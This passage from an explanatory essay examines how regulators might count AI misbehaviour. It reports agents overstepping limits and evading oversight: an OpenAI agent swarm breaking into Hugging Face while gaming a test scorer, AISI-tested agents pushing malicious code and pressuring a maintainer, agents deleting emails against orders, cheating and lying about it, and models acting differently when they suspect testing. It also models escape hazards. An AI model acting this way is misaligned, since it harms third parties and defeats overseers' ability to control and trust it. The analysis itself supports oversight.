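People who want regulators to concentrate on present harms can accept that the statistics forecast catastrophe poorly and still call them the best evidence available. A company has strong reasons to stop its chatbot from encouraging a suicidal teenager. If it can't do that with a system that isn't resisting, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it to control one that is. Investigators can also identify the victims of present harms and read the chat logs, whereas estimates of catastrophe rest heavily on judgement.

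This argument is a good reason to take a bad record seriously, but a much weaker reason to be reassured by a good one. The safeguards that keep a chatbot from giving cruel advice may have nothing to do with those that would stop an agent from copying itself to another company's computers.

People who worry more about catastrophe fear that officials would focus on whatever harms they counted. Texas City gives this fear some support. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP's managers tried to make the refinery safer between 2002 and 2005, but they concentrated on slips, trips, falls and vehicle accidents while process safety kept getting worse. An AI agency that the public judged by its annual count of chatbot deaths might likewise assign its best investigators to companion apps and leave nobody to examine the AI agents used inside AI companies.

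Reading too much into everyday harms is also risky. Stix and colleagues warn that without a clear definition of loss of control, people may "cry wolf" over events that fall well short of it, and the public may come to dismiss the real threat as speculation. If campaigners presented every chatbot death as a sign of approaching catastrophe, several years of deaths without a catastrophe could discredit them, even though those years would be weak evidence that the danger was small.

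Whether the two concerns compete depends partly on what an agency has the power to investigate. An agency that investigates chatbot deaths needs access to companies' logs, engineers who understand how the companies train their models, and authority to demand documents. All of these would also help it investigate a misbehaving AI agent. But if the law gave it access only to consumer products, its staff could become very good at investigating companion apps without ever seeing the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe.

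## Can misaligned behaviour itself be counted?

An agent that disobeys instructions or lies about its work may hurt nobody, so a casualty count will miss it. A regulator could instead count the behaviour, much as nuclear regulators count accident precursors. Several such counts appeared in 2026, but they use different units, and the choice of unit can change a total by a factor of hundreds.

### 698 incidents on X

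One count, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), relies on users' posts on X (formerly Twitter). The researchers did the search for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation. They looked for posts with a transcript, meaning a screenshot or link showing what an AI system had written or done. Each post had to mention AI, contain an image or a link to a chat, and use either a word connected with scheming or an expression of shock.

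The search returned 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, discarded the clearly irrelevant posts and left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post, including its images, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Scores of 0 to 4 covered jokes, claims without a transcript and odd behaviour that could easily be an ordinary error. 895 posts scored 5 or more.

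Many of those posts described the same event. The researchers merged posts with similar wording, then merged reports of the same product doing the same thing within 60 days if the texts were close enough. They checked 14 widely shared stories by hand. That left 698 separate incidents:

| Score | Evidence required | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear, but partial, minor or open to some doubt | 516 |
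| 6 | Strong, but the behaviour is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong and verifiable enough to concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but the behaviour is more severe or more strategic | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous proof of serious, covert and strategic behaviour | 0 |

In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. When the volunteer who maintains the library rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In a lower-scoring case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, the chatbot Grok spent months telling a user about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist.

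These 698 cases include both scheming, which requires misalignment and concealment, and "scheming-related" behaviour, which involves only one of the two. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to tell in any single case whether an agent pursued a different aim or just misunderstood. One coding agent erased a user's entire drive after the user asked it to clear a cache, which looks more like incompetence than scheming. The most damaging incidents were generally among the hardest to attribute to scheming.

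The total also depends on the cutoff score. About 74% of the incidents scored exactly 5, so a cutoff one point higher would have reduced the count from 698 to 182. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their combined ratings. The researchers chose Opus 4.6 because it did best of nine models on those same 52 posts, so 0.77 is probably slightly too high. Still, this count has a more consistent definition than the news-based databases, because one model applied one rubric to five months of posts.

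### What a fivefold rise leaves open

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. People might have been posting more about AI, so the researchers compared this increase with two other trends. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. Posts that mentioned AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

The rate of credible incidents nearly tripled, from about two per 1,000 screened posts to six, so growth in complaints about AI can't account for the whole increase.

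The increase could have happened without models behaving worse. Several new agent products came out during those months, including OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents. If people gave agents three times as many tasks, misbehaviour could triple without any change in the models, and the number of complaints about chatbots wouldn't show this. Users may also have switched to models that behave differently, or given the same models more access to their files and accounts.

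Posting habits could also affect the count. If more people shared full transcripts of misbehaving agents instead of cropped screenshots, stories that would once have scored 4 would score 5. With so many incidents at the threshold, slightly better evidence could greatly increase the count. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that more use of agents or changes in reporting might explain the trend. They say they would need to know how many times a model could have schemed and didn't to measure how inclined models are to scheme.

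The count also misses any deception that worked. Users can only post about lies they notice, and programmers who notice one at work may not be allowed to share it. The researchers think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, and they are surely right. The missing cases are also likely to include the most skilful deception.

### One break-in or 700

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which fell outside California's reporting law, is harder to count. OpenAI's agents broke in while taking a cybersecurity test. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents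 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The break-in could be counted as one incident, 700 or 1,200. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) refers to "thousands" of agents. In a series like the one from X, counting each agent separately would make one week in July outweigh the 698 incidents that users posted in five months, while counting the break-in once would give it the same weight as a chatbot inventing ticket numbers.

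An incident's start and end dates are also open to interpretation. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, explains that they looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. One could reasonably count these events as one incident or three.

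An AI register could count events and participants separately, as FARS does with fatal crashes and deaths, and list the break-in as one event with 700 participants. The number of events would show how often safeguards failed, and the number of participants would give some idea of scale.

The 700 participants do not provide 700 independent pieces of evidence about how agents behave, because most were copies of one unreleased model and they were reading each other's messages. Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If one agent's message persuaded hundreds of others, the investigators observed something closer to one decision than to 700.

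### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Later that month, agents misbehaved during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took unapproved action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and pressured its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

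| | All seven models | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 122 | 43 | 35 |
| Runs with unapproved action | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Unapproved actions | 19 | 17 | 2 |

AISI counts all this as one incident and warns that the 19 actions "were not separate incidents", since most belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. The figure of nine runs for Mythos 5 comes from its developer, Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

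The denominator is known here, unlike on X. Mythos 5 took unapproved action in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. Chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 50 if the runs were independent, but they weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind.

The 21% rate also doesn't show how Mythos 5 behaves in ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off safeguards against misuse. In some runs, it also worded the task wrongly, so that the task appeared to have no legitimate solution. Agents misbehaved in some of the other runs too, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation, but the rate might well have been lower without it.

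### How a chance of escape builds up

The Hugging Face break-in and the AISI incident both involved agents that kept trying after the approved route had failed or seemed closed. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) proposes measuring this behaviour by counting attempts instead of incidents.

Each time an agent tries something, one of four things happens. It completes the task as approved, it stops safely (by giving up or asking a person), it escapes its scope by doing something outside its approved limits, or it carries on to another attempt. A hazard is the chance that a particular ending occurs at one attempt, given that the agent is still going. The hazard of escape has two parts:

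escape hazard = chance that the agent tries something out of scope × chance that the environment lets it succeed

Bouke calls an agent's tendency to attempt an escape the attempt disposition, and the share of attempts that succeed the boundary yield. Suppose one agent tries to leave its scope in 20% of attempts, and barriers stop 95% of those tries. Another tries in only 1% of attempts but faces no barriers. Both escape in 1% of attempts, so they would look equally dangerous in an incident count, even though the first agent needs retraining and the second needs barriers. Bouke cautions that the two parts can't be fully separated, because an agent's inclination to try also depends on what its environment offers.

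Let s, g and e be the hazards of approved completion, safe stopping and escape, and let h be their sum. If they stay constant, the chance of an escape within K attempts is:

(e ÷ h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

The first factor is the share of all endings that are escapes. The second is the chance that the run has ended at all by attempt K. Bouke works through two agents that never stop safely and are each as likely to escape as to finish:

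| Chance per attempt of finishing | Chance per attempt of escaping | Escape within 10 attempts | Escape with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.2% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 44.6% | 50% |

In a test that allowed ten attempts, the second agent would look nearly five times as dangerous as the first. With no limit on attempts, the two would be equally likely to escape. A published escape rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many attempts the agent had.

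The first agent's operator could also use the formula to limit the number of attempts, allowing five but not six to keep the chance of escape below 5%. This only works if the hazards are constant, and an agent that can identify its last attempt may behave differently on it.

Letting an agent stop safely has the most effect on long, impossible tasks. Suppose an agent can't finish its task and has a 1% chance of escaping at each attempt. If it never gives up, it has a 63% chance of escaping within 100 attempts. If it also has a 3% chance of stopping at each attempt, its chance of escaping falls to about 25%. ImpossibleBench, which Bouke cites, gives agents tasks that they can pass only by cheating. When GPT-5 could flag such a task for human review, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%.

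The chance that at least one agent escapes rises quickly with the number running at once. If each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of escaping and they act independently, the chance that at least one escapes is about 70%. The Hugging Face agents shared their findings, so this calculation doesn't apply to them. Sharing could make an escape more likely by spreading a method that works, or less likely if agents pass on reasons to stop. Bouke suggests testing this by giving groups of agents the same total number of attempts and letting only some of the groups communicate.

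### What incident reports and tests leave out

Bouke then audited 22 incidents and 102 evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 to check whether published evidence contains the information required to use the model.

Of Bouke's 22 incidents, 12 happened in evaluations, six in internal tests and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. Only one happened in ordinary use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues excluded experiments and found 698 incidents in posts on X. The results differ because Bouke required a report from the developer, an evaluator or a government to include an incident, and those organisations mostly examine their own tests.

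In 13 cases the report says the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help, and five reports don't mention stopping. In at least six incidents, the agent couldn't have completed its task within the rules, and another nine reports don't make clear whether it could. When a second reader repeated this part of the audit without seeing Bouke's answers, the two agreed on only 55% of the incidents.

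Impossible tasks may greatly affect incident counts. Of the test tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board, 93% were ones no model had ever solved, though these made up only 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents probably also spend longer on tasks they can't solve, which gives them more time to write messages. Even so, a developer that removed impossible tasks from its tests might see far fewer incidents without having improved its model.

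The evaluations contain more numbers but have similar gaps. Of the 102 evaluations, 87 recorded agents going out of scope or breaking the rules of a task, but only 26 recorded safe stopping as a separate result, and 20 recorded both. Seventy-nine scored an agent that ran out of attempts the same as one that failed. The evaluations used 17 definitions of an attempt, ranging from a single use of a tool to a minute of elapsed time. None published everything needed to estimate all the hazards.

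Few evaluations separate blocked attempts from successful ones, although the difference can be large. In one study that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. Another found no unauthorised action in 840 runs, but the environment blocked prohibited tools, so an agent that tried to use one would still have counted as well behaved.

In this audit, a single researcher, Bouke, judged other people's evaluations by what Bouke's own model requires. Many of those evaluations had different purposes, but a regulator who wanted to compare agents would run into the same gaps.

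### Comparing models on the same test

The security company Gray Swan avoids some of these problems by giving every model the same tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary work, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case that counts as cheating, in which an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. Gray Swan has run this test on 20 models. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

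| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Of the counts of misbehaviour here, this one is closest in form to a casualty statistic, because it has a known denominator, one definition for every product and an author that doesn't sell the models. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too wide to be an artefact of scoring.

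Small differences in the average are less reliable. A model that cheated in one run in five of a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8%, the same as a model that cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. The first has a specific fault that its developer might fix, while the second could misbehave anywhere. The average also gives every scenario equal weight, although customers may meet some daily and others almost never.

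AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI calls its results lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cheating.

Developers also publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Their tests can go into more detail than an outsider's because developers can examine a model's internal workings. But each company chooses its own scenarios, so a higher rate of misaligned behaviour in one company's card may only mean that its tests were harder.

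### Models that recognise a test

A more troubling weakness of all test-based rates is that a model, unlike a car in a crash test, may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The measured rate could then fall even if the model behaves no differently when it thinks its actions are real. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it takes for real work and 1% of the runs it suspects are tests. If it suspects half of the test runs, testers will measure a rate of 5.5%. If its successor misbehaves at the same two rates but suspects 96% of the test runs, they will measure 1.4%. The developer could report that misbehaviour had fallen by three quarters, although customers would notice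 no improvement.

The 96% doesn't prove that this is happening, because a model can consider that something might be a test without concluding that it is, or acting on that conclusion. Anthropic's system card has a figure closer to measuring whether a model acts on such a conclusion. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a review of the model's internal workings linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A regulator would need to know the size and direction of that effect to correct a test result.

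Testers can't rely on a model to disclose that it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

The test rate could also be too high, because a model that thinks everyone around it is simulated may do things it wouldn't do to real people. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put Mythos 5 through simulated versions of the same test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). It often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning refers to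 a simulation. That seems right, since a model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do as much damage as one that doesn't care whether it harms people.

Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the test.

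### What developers find in their own records

Records of AI systems doing real work would avoid much of this problem, and developers hold most of them. The searches developers have published so far show roughly what such a count would look like, though the most extensive one covers tests and training.

In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a wider search that followed, covering about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

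Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of transcripts in which an agent probably had no way to reach another organisation's systems. Transcripts in which the agent had no internet access shouldn't count as exposure to this kind of incident, just as the miles a car travels on a transporter don't count as exposure to crashes.

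The result, "no other cases of similar or worse severity", also leaves open how many milder cases there were, and a rise in those might be an earlier warning. In addition, one Claude model was checking the work of others, so if the models share a blind spot, the reviewer could miss what the agent missed.

BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?* reports that METR catalogued 44 incidents involving agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks those agents had carried out. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has searched about 40,000 transcripts of its own past tests for misbehaviour it had overlooked.

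Disclosure can also be slow. One event in Bouke's audit happened in an internal test in October 2025 and became public in September 2026. A series with such delays could help people judge last year's safeguards, but it would give little warning of new problems.

Outsiders can't yet produce such a series. The Decoder reports that, in METR's view, a thorough independent investigation would require complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. Investigators would also need to search the training data to find out how often similar incidents had occurred during training.
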